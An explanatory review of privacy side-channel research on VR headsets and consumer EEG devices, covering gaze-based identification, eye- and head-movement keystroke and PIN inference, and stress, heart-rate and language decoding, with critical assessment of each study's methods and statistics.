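The researchers cut the 4.1% to 2.4% by combining four models. That is within the 3% allowed by the biometric requirements of FIDO, an industry standard for signing in.

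Most of this accuracy depends on having both axes. The difference between them is the personal correction from calibration, and a model given that difference alone still had an equal error rate of only 0.27%. So the best results probably depend more on the anatomy of the eye, or on the calibration file, than on how people move their eyes.

Each participant calibrated once and took part in one session, so the two recordings in every comparison shared the same calibration, and some people may have kept the headset on throughout. Calibrating again on another day would give slightly different measurements. Lohr and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Until someone repeats the test with new calibrations, 0.04% is best read as a lower limit on the error.

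A platform attacker can see both axes, but an app that receives gaze data would normally get only the line of sight. The bottom half of the table is therefore a better guide to what an app attacker could do. Khan and colleagues found similar equal error rates, 6.7% to 8.8%, with EKYT on their three smaller datasets. At an error rate of 3%, a search of 1,000 people would produce about 30 false matches.

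Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis report that their program identified people among 407 candidates with 96.61% accuracy from about 38 seconds of watching a video in VR. Guessing would be right 0.25% of the time. Accuracy was 72% for following a jumping dot, 68% for a gliding dot, 57% for reading and 44% for a task in which the eyes turn inward and outward together.

Everyone watched the same video, which makes differences between viewers easier to pick out, much as the repeated cuts do in Beat Saber. An advertiser could get the same advantage by showing everyone the same clip.

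Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis say they trained on the first two sessions of each of the 407 people and tested on the third, but three sessions of five tasks for 407 people would make 6,105 recordings, and the dataset has only 5,020. Either the test covered fewer people or the researchers divided the data in some other way. Their program also used the length of the recording, which isn't an eye movement, and data recorded at 250 samples a second, while they put current consumer headsets at 60 to 90. The 96.61% result shows that a shared video can be a powerful aid to identification, but it needs independent replication.

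Lohr and colleagues measured how the accuracy of re-identifying people by gaze fell as the number of candidates grew to 5,000. They extended the curve and estimated that their model would do no better than guessing among about 148,000 people. They conclude that gaze alone cannot re-identify people in a sufficiently large pool.

That seems too reassuring given their own figures. At the strict setting, the model they used for this estimate accepted the right person about 29% of the time and one stranger in 50,000. A search of 148,000 people would therefore turn up about three strangers on average. An attacker who chose at random among the matches would be right in roughly 9% of searches, compared with 0.0007% by guessing. The curve drops to zero at 148,000 because of the formula they fitted, so that number doesn't mark a population size at which people become safe.

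How long a gaze signature lasts is less clear. In *Eye Know You Too* (2022), Lohr and Komogortsev reported that it can remain stable for up to three years, but they tested only 59 people. When set to accept one stranger in 10,000, their system needed at least 30 seconds of data to bring the rejection rate for genuine users down to about 5%.

An attacker can also combine gaze with head and hand movement. According to *GAZELEAK* (Heo, Lee and Kim, 2026), Aziz and Komogortsev identified users from the combined signals even after applying privacy protection to each one separately (*Exploring the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data*, 2024).

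### Passwords typed by eye

Vision Pro wearers can also type on a virtual keyboard by looking at each key and pinching. Because their eyes have to land on every key in turn, anything that moves with their eyes can reveal what they type. This is true even though the keyboard is visible only inside the headset and Apple doesn't let apps see where the wearer is looking.

Wang and colleagues found such a signal in the Persona, the lifelike avatar that represents a Vision Pro wearer in video calls and copies their eye movements. Their GAZEploit attack requires only a video of the avatar, from a call or a public livestream, and no software on the victim's headset.

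The attack estimates the avatar's gaze direction in each frame and then looks for periods of typing, when the gaze hops around a small area and blinking slows down. In one demonstration, the wearer blinked once in 40 seconds of typing, compared with about once every seven seconds otherwise. Each pause in the gaze is probably a key press. The attacker doesn't know where the wearer has placed the keyboard, but nearly everything people type includes keys near its edges, so the attacker can estimate its position from the spread of the pauses.

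Wang and colleagues recorded 23 people on Zoom calls as they typed messages, passwords and passcodes, watched a video, chatted and played a game. A second experiment on typed sentences brought the total to 30 participants. Their program detected 96.8% of key presses, but about one in seven of its detections was false. The table gives its accuracy for single characters in the first experiment.

| What people typed | First guess correct | Correct key among five guesses |
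|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 92.1% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 86.1% |
| Passwords | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Passcodes | 59.1% | 73.0% |

The paper's headline claim of over 80% accuracy comes from the right-hand column, which overstates the danger to passwords because an attacker needs every character. If errors occur independently, the five guesses for each character will include the correct one throughout a 12-character password only about 4% of the time (0.77^12), and throughout an eight-character password about 12% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculate that an old computer could try all the remaining combinations in seconds or hours, but this would find the password only if every correct character were among the guesses.

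Messages are more exposed because an attacker can use a dictionary to correct mistakes. In the sentence experiment, the program recovered 858 of the 1,575 words, taking 4.3 guesses on average. Accuracy rose by around ten percentage points as people got used to typing with their eyes, so experienced users may be easier targets than these beginners.

Wang and colleagues report that the program correctly guessed 8.3% of whole six-digit passcodes on the first attempt, 16.6% within four attempts and 25.0% within 32. The Vision Pro allows ten failed attempts, so someone with both the video and the headset could expect to unlock it between a sixth and a quarter of the time.

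Apple's security team reproduced the attack, recorded the flaw as CVE-2024-40865 and issued a fix in visionOS 1.3, according to Wang and colleagues. A fix is possible because Apple controls the avatar and can stop its eyes from following the wearer's during typing, so the video no longer contains the eye movements the attack relies on.

Even if a headset hides gaze data from apps, foveated rendering may also leak it. Objects near the point of gaze take more work to draw, so the load on the graphics processor changes as the eyes move. *EyeSpy* (2026), from Virginia Tech, describes an attack that uses those changes to reconstruct where the wearer is looking.

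It is harder to hide what a user's head movements reveal than what an avatar reveals. People usually turn their heads a little when they look from one target to another. Heo and colleagues explain that the brain sends commands to the eyes and neck together, largely without the person's control.

An earlier attack, TyPose, used a background app on the headset to read the head's position and rotation, which required no special permission. Software then used this data to work out what the wearer had typed on a virtual keyboard. The wearers in that study pointed with a controller or a hand, so the leak doesn't depend on gaze typing, and blocking access to the eye tracker wouldn't stop it.

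TyPose was tested on a fairly easy task. According to Wang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival attack, participants typed five-word strings drawn from a pool of 60 words, all either two or six letters long, and TyPose first needed samples from the victim. Picking one word out of 60 is much easier than reading a private message or a random password. The study is better evidence that head movement carries information about typing than of how much an attacker could read in practice.

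GAZELEAK uses the same movement but needs no access to the headset, an app or an avatar, because the attacker films the wearer from across a room. Each visible pinch shows when the wearer presses a key, and the slight turn of the head between two pinches suggests the distance and direction from one key to the next. The program then ranks all one million possible six-digit codes by how well they fit the five movements.

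Heo and colleagues tested the attack on 18 codes, six from each of three people, with five recordings of each code. When the program was trained only on the other two people, its first ten guesses included the correct code for 10 of the 18 codes. Ten random guesses would include the correct code once in 100,000 cases. The program succeeded on all six of the first person's codes, four of the second's and none of the third's. For the third person, the correct code typically ranked around 12,800th, which is much better than the 500,000th expected by chance but too low to be guessed within a ten-attempt limit.

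All three participants co-wrote the paper and knew what the attack was designed to detect, so they may have turned their heads either more or less than an ordinary user would. The third also kept glancing at a copy of the code displayed above the keypad, which would have interfered with the program's analysis. The camera recorded in 4K from directly in front, though in further tests the attack still worked at much lower video quality.

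The number of recordings also matters. With one instead of five, even a program trained on the victim's own labelled movements typically found all six of the first person's codes, one of the second's and none of the third's. A stranger who films someone unlocking a headset once in a café is therefore much less of a threat than a colleague who sees that person unlock it every morning. The experiment shows that the leak exists, but three people are too few to estimate how many users it affects.

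Heo and colleagues reported their findings to Apple but don't mention a response. Apple can't stop a bystander's camera from seeing the wearer's head, but it could change the keypad. With a smaller keypad, users would move their heads less to look at the keys, but they would make more mistakes. Shuffling the digits each time would break the link between head movements and a particular code, and prevent an attacker from combining several recordings. Users would have to search for each digit, though, and Heo and colleagues suggest shuffling only when the risk is higher, such as in public.

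## Inferring stress and emotion from pupils and voice

The cameras that track a wearer's gaze also film the pupils, whose width changes with mental effort and emotion. A headset's microphones pick up changes in the voice, and its motion sensors can register breathing and heartbeat. These signals all vary with arousal, the body's general level of activation, which ranges from drowsiness to panic.

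Arousal affects the body mainly through the autonomic nervous system, which works without conscious control. The system's sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch returns it to rest. As arousal rises, the pupils widen, the heart usually beats faster and breathing quickens. The voice changes less directly, because the breath is stronger and the muscles in the larynx are tighter.

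Because these signals share a cause, one can sometimes be used to estimate another. In *Eyes as Windows to the Heart*, Kosasih, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used recordings of ten people to build models that predict heart rate from the pupils. Blocking access to a heart-rate sensor may therefore not keep heart rate private.

### Pupils respond mostly to light

Mathôt (2018) explains in *Pupillometry* that two muscles control the width of the pupil. A ring-shaped muscle under parasympathetic control narrows it, and a muscle under sympathetic control, with fibres arranged like spokes, widens it. The locus coeruleus, a small brain region that is most active when a person is alert, activates the widening muscle and inhibits the narrowing one.

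The pupil ranges from about 2 to 8 millimetres across, so the light entering the eye can vary by a factor of 16. It starts to narrow about 0.2 seconds after a light comes on and reaches its minimum within about 1.5 seconds, but can take many seconds to widen again in the dark.

Mental effort changes pupil size much less than light does. In a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty, people's pupils widened as they held more digits in memory. *Binaural Fusion and Listening Effort in Children Who Use Bilateral Cochlear Implants* puts the peak widening on demanding tasks at up to 20% of the pupil's resting width, one to two seconds after the task begins. For a 4-millimetre pupil, that is at most 0.8 millimetres, while a change from a dark scene to a bright one can alter the width by several millimetres. In a game with caves and sunlit fields, most of the recorded change in pupil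 size would therefore come from the lighting unless the recording was corrected for it.

A VR headset is unusually well suited to correcting for the effect of light on pupil size, because it blocks out the room and its software can read what is on the display. *To Shelter or Not To Shelter* (2024), a VR study of how people respond to tornado alerts, first spent a minute recording how each participant's pupils reacted to different light levels, then subtracted the expected light response from later measurements. *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays* (2023) calculated the light reaching the eye from the colour values of every pixel. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* reports that one comparison of such methods got the best results by weighting the area the person was looking at and the background separately.

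These corrections are only partial. *Arousal-based pupil modulation is dictated by luminance* indicates that the effect of arousal depends on brightness, so subtracting a fixed light response cannot fully isolate it. Pupils also narrow when people look at something close. Older people's pupils take longer to start responding to light, so a correction tuned on students may be inaccurate for them.

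An attacker who later obtains only a file of pupil widths cannot make the correction. With see-through glasses, room light also matters, and an app would need a light sensor or the outward-facing camera to estimate it.

Even the pupil's response to light can reveal private information, such as what someone is paying attention to without looking at it. Mathôt describes experiments in which people kept their eyes on the centre of a display that was bright on one side and dark on the other. Their pupils were slightly smaller when they attended to the bright side, and researchers could tell which side a person was attending to from a single trial with about 90% accuracy. The display was designed to produce this effect, though, and the signal would be much less clear in an ordinary virtual room.

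### Measuring mental effort in a headset

VR driving studies suggest that pupil changes are detectable outside such simple tasks. In *Towards Everyday Virtual Reality through Eye Tracking* (2022), some drivers received cues about pedestrians who were about to become a hazard. Their pupils were detectably wider than at baseline from about 1.4 seconds on the study's timeline, compared with 2.4 seconds for drivers without the cues. In both groups, pupils widened by about 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. The one-second gap is less certain, because each start time is the point where the p-value fell just below 0.05 (0.048 and 0.0489), and a little noise could shift either one.

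*Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* also describes programs that used pupil width and other eye features to predict mental workload in simulated driving and flying, with about 80% accuracy. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if a program only had to tell easy stretches from hard ones. At 80%, the predictions are useful for adapting a training course but are a poor basis for judging one trainee at a given moment.

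Many of the studies are small. *Exploring Eye Tracking to Detect Cognitive Load in Complex Virtual Reality Training* (2024) recruited 22 students and lost three of their recordings to technical problems. Participants rated their workload on a questionnaire after the VR session, so the ratings cannot show which moments were hard. *C-LISTEN* (2026), a pilot study of navigation by sound in VR, found wider pupils with higher workload when the guiding sounds were classical music or natural sounds.

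Given these results, a headset can probably detect changes in mental effort when it has data on the scene and a baseline for the wearer. The evidence that it can infer mental effort from a stranger's pupils in everyday use is much weaker.

### What stress does to the voice

The pitch of a voice depends on how often the vocal folds open and close, roughly 100 to 200 times a second in most adults' speech. Jitter is the small variation in length from one cycle to the next, and shimmer is the variation in strength. At 200 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 5 milliseconds, so a jitter of 1% is a difference of 0.05 milliseconds, which background noise and call compression can easily distort.

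Stress tends to raise pitch by tightening the vocal folds, which makes them vibrate faster. Studies disagree about whether it raises or lowers jitter and shimmer. Pitch also rises when people are delighted or talking over a noisy game. A pitch that is normal for one speaker may be a sign of agitation in another, so without a sample of someone's calm voice, a program has little basis for comparison.

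Programs that recognise emotion in speech therefore use many features at once, but they are often trained on recordings of actors. In RAVDESS, a widely used collection, 24 professional actors speak the same two sentences in eight emotional tones. If researchers split such recordings at random, the same voices and sentences appear in both the training and test data, the flaw that inflated the BrainPhone scores. Accuracy usually falls when the speakers are new. A new language adds difficulty because languages use pitch differently, and in Mandarin pitch distinguishes words. Real conversation is harder still, because feelings are milder and more mixed than an actor's, and listeners may not agree on the right label.

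Depression is a somewhat better target because researchers can compare a program's result with a standard questionnaire. Alexa Mazur and colleagues at the voice-analysis company Kintsugi reported in 2025 that their program, using less than half a minute of speech, detected about 71% of people whose questionnaire answers suggested moderate or severe depression and cleared about 74% of the others. If ten people in a group of 100 were depressed, a program with those rates would flag seven of them and about 24 of the other 90.

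Vendors have sold voice stress analysis to police forces as a lie detector without enough evidence that it works. They have claimed that lying causes stress and that stress alters tiny tremors in the voice. Kelly Damphousse and colleagues tested two commercial programs in an Oklahoma jail in the 2000s, asking new arrestees about recent drug use and checking their answers with urine tests. On average, the programs caught about 15% of the lies and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the truthful answers.

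The arrestees lied less often than arrestees in an earlier survey that didn't use the programs, so the programs may have deterred lying even though they could barely detect it. That could explain why some officers believed the programs worked. A more precise microphone would not solve the basic problem that truthful people can be frightened and liars can be calm.

### Heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure from headset motion

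A headset presses against the face, so its motion sensors pick up faint vibrations from breathing and from the pulse in facial blood vessels. *FaceReader* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) used these vibrations to estimate breathing and heart rates. It collected the data through ordinary apps and a website, without a permission prompt for the motion sensors.

Their program filtered out larger movements, then used a model trained on other people to reconstruct the breathing and heartbeat signals. In a test with 13 people on the Meta Quest, the reported errors were under 0.62 breaths and 0.92 heartbeats a minute. On the HTC Vive Pro Eye, the heart-rate error was up to 3.62 beats a minute, which would still be small enough to distinguish a resting heart rate from a racing one.

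Participants mostly sat, stood or used controllers to browse. The walking test covered two metres in about three seconds, less time than most people take for one breath at rest. The study therefore provides good evidence of a leak when the wearer is fairly still, but little evidence about vigorous games.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated body fat, with errors of about 4.4 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the headset and signal. Body fat among the ten people tested ranged from 7.8% to 28.9%. If their values were spread evenly over that range, guessing the midpoint for everyone would give an average error of about 5.3 points, so this attack may reveal almost nothing about body fat.

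*BPSniff* (Ye, Mahdad and colleagues, 2025) estimated blood pressure from the Quest's motion sensors. The program was tested on each of 37 people after being trained on the other 36. Its mean error for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, was 1.75 mmHg. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average, so a program that read 10 mmHg too high for one person and 10 too low for the next would have a mean error of zero. The standard deviation of the errors better shows how far off a single reading may be.

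| Wearer's activity | Average systolic error (mmHg) | Standard deviation (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 1.78 | 5.79 |
| Sudden change of posture | 3.89 | 7.26 |
| Walking | 4.86 | 6.92 |
| Playing a game | 5.81 | 8.34 |
| *Limit in the standard for blood pressure monitors* | *5* | *8* |

In the main test, about three-quarters of the systolic blood pressure readings were within 5 mmHg of the reference monitor, which is impressive for a sensor meant to track head movement. The results for gaming did not meet the standard, and the games were gentle, such as poker, pool and chess.

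The attack also needs a high sampling rate. Ye and colleagues took 1,000 samples a second and found that accuracy met the standard only at about 350 or more. At 100 a second, the standard deviation more than doubled, to 12.13 mmHg. Ordinary VR tracking data is sampled far less often than 350 times a second, so a Beat Saber recording is probably too coarse to reveal blood pressure, though slower sensors can still give an approximate heart rate.

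Restricting the motion sensors would not block every way of measuring a wearer's heartbeat. *egoPPG* (Braun, Armani and colleagues, 2025) recovered heart activity from eye-tracking cameras by following changes in the skin around the eyes and combining them with data from the motion sensors. Meta's newer research glasses, Project Aria 2, do not need this method because, as *egoPPG* notes, they include a heart-rate sensor that touches the skin.

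### Arousal is not an emotion

Even a headset that measures all of this correctly can detect only that the wearer is aroused, not whether they are frightened, thrilled or doing mental arithmetic. *Pupillary and Microsaccadic Responses to Cognitive Effort and Emotional Arousal* reports that pupils widen more for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. Mathôt concludes that anything that activates the mind widens the pupil, and calls attempts to tie the response to specific mental processes "doomed to fail". Heart rate is similarly ambiguous, and it also rises with physical exertion, which many VR games involve.

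*egoEMOTION* (Jammot, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether glasses can do better. The researchers recorded 43 people wearing Meta's Project Aria research glasses, with a pulse sensor added to the nose pad. Participants watched nine short clips chosen to produce particular emotions and did seven activities, including painting, playing a horror game and eating unpleasant jelly beans. After each clip or activity, they rated their arousal, how pleasant the feeling was (valence) and how much in control they felt (dominance). They also divided 100 points among eight emotions and a neutral option.

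The researchers tested their programs on people left out of training and scored the programs by F1, which combines the share of "high" predictions that were right with the share of truly high cases found. A perfect score is 1. The last column below is calculated from the random scores, assuming random guesses were "high" as often as the participants' answers were.

| Rating (high or low) | Signals from the glasses | Random guessing | Always answering "high" |
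|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.78 | 0.64 | about 0.78 |
| Valence | 0.76 | 0.55 | about 0.71 |
| Dominance | 0.68 | 0.57 | about 0.73 |

If that assumption holds, the glasses detected arousal no better than a program that ignores its sensors. The results for individual signals are consistent with this, since pupils, blinks, gaze and head movement all scored between 0.75 and 0.78 for arousal. The glasses did slightly better on valence, which is surprising because arousal should be easier to detect.

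The glasses scored 0.46 at naming the strongest of the nine feelings, against 0.11 for random guessing. Disgust reached 0.65 and fear 0.55, but excitement only 0.12. These scores may reflect recognition of the tasks rather than the emotions, because everybody did the same 16 tasks. A program that could tell when someone was eating a jelly bean could answer "disgust" without detecting any disgust.

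Jammot and colleagues acknowledge this problem for head movement, but reply that it predicted emotion better during the clips, when everyone was simply watching, than during the activities. However, their head-movement features include the sum of all the measurements in a recording, which grows with the recording's length. If the clips differed in length, the program could have learned which clip was playing from its duration. Head movement alone scored 0.44, almost as much as all the glasses' signals together. Tiny facial movements around the eyes, which the researchers averaged instead of summing, scored 0.14. These scores don't prove that duration explains the result, but a test on new clips and activities would settle it.

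### When the app knows what the wearer is seeing

However, a real attacker can use the same shortcut. The company running a horror game knows that a monster appeared one second before the player's pupils widened, and if the player also stepped back, fear is a sensible guess. A company that controls the scene can therefore use information that would be a confound in an experiment.

That is a good argument, but it implies that much of the accuracy comes from knowing the scene. If 70 of 100 players find the monster frightening, a program that always answers "fear" is right 70% of the time without any sensors. The body signals are useful only if they help identify the other 30 players. Jammot and colleagues compare their main results with random guessing, which cannot show how much the sensors added to knowledge of the task.

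Adding more sensors does not reliably make it clear what a person is feeling, either. When Jammot and colleagues added a chest heart monitor, a breathing belt and skin sensors to the glasses, the score for naming emotions stayed at 0.46. *How Do We Evaluate Experiences in Immersive Environments?* (2026) describes an experiment with simulated wind in VR in which heart-rate variability indicated relaxation, but breathing and EEG showed no significant change. A program that combined those signals would still need a rule for choosing which one to rely on.

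An attacker probably gains more from repeated measurements, as with gaze. An app could record which products consistently widen a wearer's pupils at matched brightness, without identifying an emotion. An advertiser who learned that someone reliably reacts to gambling offers could exploit that without knowing whether the reaction was excitement or dread, so the weakness of emotion recognition gives wearers only limited protection.

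Mistaken inferences can also do harm. An employer might use VR training to screen staff for a stressful job. A trainee who is concentrating hard may have the same wide pupils and quick pulse as one who is panicking, so the software might mark both as unable to cope. The trainee who was concentrating would have trouble proving it wrong, since the only other evidence is their own account of how they felt. EU law already bans some emotion inference at work and in schools.

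Of the 50 papers on technical defences that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 42 try to prevent recognition and only one tries to hide cognitive or emotional states. Designers of further defences of this kind will have to decide what counts as success, because a program that can no longer identify a person's emotion correctly may still infer a wrong one.

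## What brain and muscle signals reveal

Only a faint, blurred part of the brain's activity reaches the scalp, and consumer EEG headsets record it with few electrodes, so they do not necessarily reveal more than a pupil or a pulse can. Electrodes at the wrist recover what someone writes far more accurately, even though they are much further from the brain.

### What an electrode on the scalp picks up

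The current from a single brain cell is too weak to detect through the skull. A scalp electrode registers a voltage, usually a few tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt), only when many thousands of neighbouring cells are active at the same time. EEG shows when this activity happened to within milliseconds, but only roughly where, because the skull spreads the voltage over several centimetres.

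Eyes and muscles also produce voltages, often much larger than the brain's. Clenching the jaw can mask the EEG signal, and each blink causes a spike at the forehead. Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012) point out in *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* that gaming headsets have many electrodes at the front of the head because facial expressions give a stronger signal than the brain and so control games more reliably. EEG recordings from these headsets therefore include signals from the face as well as the brain.

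Researchers usually divide EEG into frequency bands. Mandal and colleagues count activity below 4 cycles a second as delta, 4 to 8 as theta, 8 to 12 as alpha, 12 to 30 as beta and 30 to 40 as gamma. Delta waves dominate deep sleep, alpha waves strengthen when people relax or close their eyes, and beta waves accompany alertness. These associations are loose. Muscle activity overlaps with the beta and gamma bands, so tension in the forehead can be mistaken for alertness.

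### Alertness and illness

The strength of each EEG band is a good guide to whether someone is asleep and a fair guide to whether they are drowsy. Martinovic and colleagues list studies that used EEG to estimate drowsiness in drivers and mental workload in air-traffic controllers. Finer distinctions are much harder to make. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a public benchmark in which programs distinguished four kinds of imagined movement with 43.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants were also trying to produce a clear signal, unlike someone wearing headphones at work.

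EEG can also carry medical information, since doctors use it to diagnose epilepsy. Mandal and Saxena (2024), in *Disease Detector*, describe an attack that infers epilepsy from a cheap consumer headset while the wearer sits, walks or runs. The reported scores of 82% to 94% are surprisingly high, because a single routine hospital recording misses the typical discharges in about half of people with epilepsy. A program trained on only a few patients may also learn to recognise those patients rather than the disease.

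Even if the 90% accuracy were real, most of the people flagged would not have epilepsy. Among 1,000 wearers, about seven would have it. A program that was right 90% of the time about both patients and healthy people would flag about six of the seven, along with about 99 people who don't have epilepsy. An insurer that acted on those results would mostly penalise healthy people.

Martinovic and colleagues also mention laboratory EEG studies of prejudice, religious belief and sexual orientation. Those studies were done under optimised conditions, so they suggest what future attackers might look for but don't show that a headband can detect it now.

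### Flashing images to find a secret

Some brain responses are too small to see in a single recording but become visible when a program averages many recordings. One is the P300, a rise in voltage that peaks about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something meaningful, such as their own name in a list of strangers' names. It is only a few microvolts high, but it arrives after a similar delay each time, while unrelated activity does not. Averaging 16 repetitions therefore keeps the P300 but cuts random background activity to a quarter of its size.

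Spelling devices for paralysed people use the P300. Rows and columns of letters flash in turn, and the letter the person wants produces the strongest response. A dishonest app developer could use the same method to find out which bank card or face a user recognises, since the app controls the display and receives the raw EEG.

Martinovic and colleagues tested this on 28 students wearing the 14-electrode Emotiv EPOC. Each student memorised a random four-digit PIN. The researchers told the students that they would have to enter its first digit afterwards, then flashed the digits 0 to 9 on a screen, 16 times each, over about 90 seconds. The program's first guess at that digit was right for about 20% of students (roughly six), compared with the 10% (roughly three) expected by chance. Random guessing would do at least that well 5% to 6% of the time.

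The other tests strengthen the evidence for a leak. The program's first guess at the month of birth was right for almost 60% of students, against 8% by chance, although an on-screen question had just asked for the month and probably put it in their minds. A test with bank logos failed because the students recognised all the banks. The attack works only if the answer stands out from the alternatives, which limits the questions an attacker can ask.

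The paper's main result is that the attacks cut entropy, a measure of uncertainty, by about 15% to 40%. For a digit, a 20% cut would be like narrowing ten equally likely options to six. The measure also overstates the reduction in small studies. With 28 people, even random guesses would appear to cut entropy by about 7%, as much as the weakest reported result, because they would be unevenly distributed by chance.

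Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018) confirmed in *Side-channel attacks against the human brain* that partial PIN recovery from EEG is possible. Mandal and colleagues explain that the attack used a 32-electrode research system, was trained on each victim's responses, and picked the real PIN out of six codes. An attacker would first have to narrow 10,000 possible PINs to six, and at that point the EEG would add little.

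Users would probably notice an app that flashed bank cards at them for a minute and a half. In *Using EEG-Based BCI Devices to Subliminally Probe for Private Information* (2013, published at a workshop in 2017), Frank, Hwu and colleagues tried showing images too briefly to notice. They played a Charlie Chaplin film to 27 students and inserted a picture every five seconds for a single frame, or 13.3 milliseconds. A quarter of the pictures showed Barack Obama, then the US president, and the rest showed a blurred face. A program trained on a separate counting task then picked which of three things each student had responded to most strongly: Obama, the blurred face or the plain film. It chose Obama for 18 of the 27. Guessing would have picked him for nine on average, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

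The students' brains could also have responded differently to the two pictures without recognising anyone. Obama's face was sharp and always appeared in the top right corner, while the other was blurred and moved among the remaining three. All the students also knew who Obama was, so the study can't show whether the program would give a different answer for someone who didn't.

The pictures weren't reliably hidden from the students either. Seven recognised Obama, and only five said they had noticed nothing odd. Frank and colleagues also used a 64-electrode research cap with conducting gel, in a dim room, so the study provides little evidence about what an attacker could learn from a consumer headset.

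### Listening in on typing

An attack that records people typing their secrets does not need to show them suspicious images. In *PEEP*, Neupane, Rahman and Saxena (2017) recorded people entering random PINs and passwords while wearing an Emotiv headset. They reasoned that the recording would reflect eye, head and hand movements as well as brain activity, and considered all of these useful to an attacker.

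Ten people clicked PINs on a virtual keyboard with a mouse. The program identified up to 43.4% of digits when trained and tested within one four-minute session, but only 31.9% when the researchers combined four sessions from the same day. Random guessing would identify 10%. If errors were independent, the program would recover a whole four-digit PIN about 3.5% of the time at the higher rate and 1% at the lower. The scores for an ATM-style keypad, a physical keypad and letter passwords came from only two people each.

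Neupane and colleagues' processing has a more serious problem. They sorted the recordings by digit, then separated the mixed signals into components one digit at a time. The separation step adapts to its data, so it can alter the recordings of 3s differently from those of 7s. A program could then tell the digits apart by these alterations instead of by the wearer's brain or muscle activity. A real attacker couldn't sort the key presses this way without already knowing the PIN.

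Neupane and colleagues also present a "global" model as a test of an attacker who trains on their own brain data and then targets someone else. But they pooled everyone's key presses before dividing them into training and test sets, so the model was trained on data from each victim. Its 31.3% accuracy therefore doesn't show that the attack works on a stranger.

### BrainPhone: spoken and heard digits

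BrainPhone, published in November 2026, goes further than PEEP because the victim only has to speak or listen. Twenty people read digits aloud and then heard recorded digits while wearing the 14-electrode Emotiv Epoc X. The table shows the scores for the four electrodes at the left front of the head, which gave the best results.

| What the program inferred | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Digit the wearer spoke | 87.85% | 10% |
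| Digit the wearer heard | 86.20% | 10% |
| Wearer's gender, while speaking | 94.97% | 50% |
| Gender of the voice the wearer heard | 93.27% | 50% |
| Which of the 20 people was speaking | 90.89% | 5% |
| Which of the 20 people was listening | 83.42% | 5% |

All of these scores come from the random split of individual samples described earlier, so they don't measure how well the program would read a new utterance.

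In the listening test, each heard digit supplied 61 successive samples, of which about 49 went into training and 12 into the test. The program could match a test sample to training samples from the same playback of the same voice, so it did not need to generalise from one voice to another. This undermines Mandal and colleagues' argument that the program must have recognised the digit itself because each digit came from ten different voices. The same problem affects the score for the speaker's gender.

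Mandal and colleagues accept that the jaw and face movements of speaking almost certainly helped their program with spoken digits. They offer the listening test, in which people heard digits, as evidence that the headset also picks up brain activity related to language, because listening doesn't involve speech movements. A valid test could support that conclusion, but this one can't because it used a random split. Muscle activity is as useful to an attacker as brain activity, but the difference is decisive for the claim that a headset reads language from the brain.

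In a test on spoken digits, Mandal and colleagues scored 74.26% with all 14 electrodes, higher with only four, and 72.24% with a single forehead electrode. They attribute this to the speech areas beneath the left front of the head and conclude that cheap headbands are no safer than larger headsets. But the four electrodes are also near the muscles of the forehead and temple, so they may also have picked up muscle signals. The scores may also reflect how easily the program matches neighbouring samples, which makes them weak evidence about which brain areas matter.

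The paper also estimates that an attacker could recover a four-digit PIN 60% of the time, but this is neither a measured success rate nor a sound projection of one. The estimate raises 87.85% to the fourth power, and 87.85% is the share of individual samples, each about 8 milliseconds long, that the program labelled correctly. The program is supposed to choose each digit by majority vote over all the samples in an utterance, and the paper doesn't report how accurate those votes are.

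An attacker also has to find the digits in hours of recording. BrainPhone uses a speech detector for this, and its 88.6% accuracy came from a fairer test. In continuous recordings, where the researchers trained it on the first half of each person's session and ran it on the second, it found 77% of utterances, and about three in ten of its detections were false. At that detection rate, it would catch all four digits of a PIN about 36% of the time if misses were independent, so even a perfect digit reader would fail on most PINs. The program also cannot reject other speech, so it will output a digit even if the wearer says "hello".

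The speech detector is the most credible part of BrainPhone. It found about three-quarters of utterances using only one forehead electrode, so even an app without microphone access can probably use a cheap headband to tell when the wearer is talking. The detector may well rely on signals from the jaw muscles.

The study recorded each person on a single day and used the same 20 people for training and testing. Training on the victim's own data is realistic for digits, because the hypothetical attacker tricks each user into reading some aloud during setup. But the study doesn't show whether the program would still work if the wearer took the headset off and put it on again another day, and this limitation also applies to the identity scores.

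### Decoding language with better instruments

Researchers using larger machines have made real progress in decoding language. They usually report a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text. A character error rate is the same calculation for letters.

Jerry Tang and colleagues (2023) had three people each listen to stories for about 16 hours in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. A program learned to predict how their brains would respond to a given phrase. A language model then proposed wordings for a new story, and the program kept those whose predicted responses best matched the scan. When a speaker said they didn't have a driver's licence yet, the program produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet".

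The program's output often captured the gist but seldom the exact words, with word error rates of 92% to 94%. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) explains that each fMRI image reflects all the words heard over several seconds, which makes it impossible to decode single words precisely. Participants could defeat the program by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story, and a program trained on other people's brains did barely better than chance. Tang and Alexander Huth later reduced the scanning needed to train the program on a new person to about an hour, but that person still had to lie motionless in the machine.

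Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is fast enough to follow individual words. It measures the magnetic fields of the same currents that produce EEG signals, but the skull distorts those fields much less than EEG signals. In Meta's Brain2Qwerty project, Lévy and colleagues compared the two methods by asking 35 volunteers to memorise short Spanish sentences and type them without seeing the text, for about an hour each. The program predicted each letter from half a second of recording around the key press, and a language model then corrected the sentence. The researchers tested the program on sentences that were not used in training.

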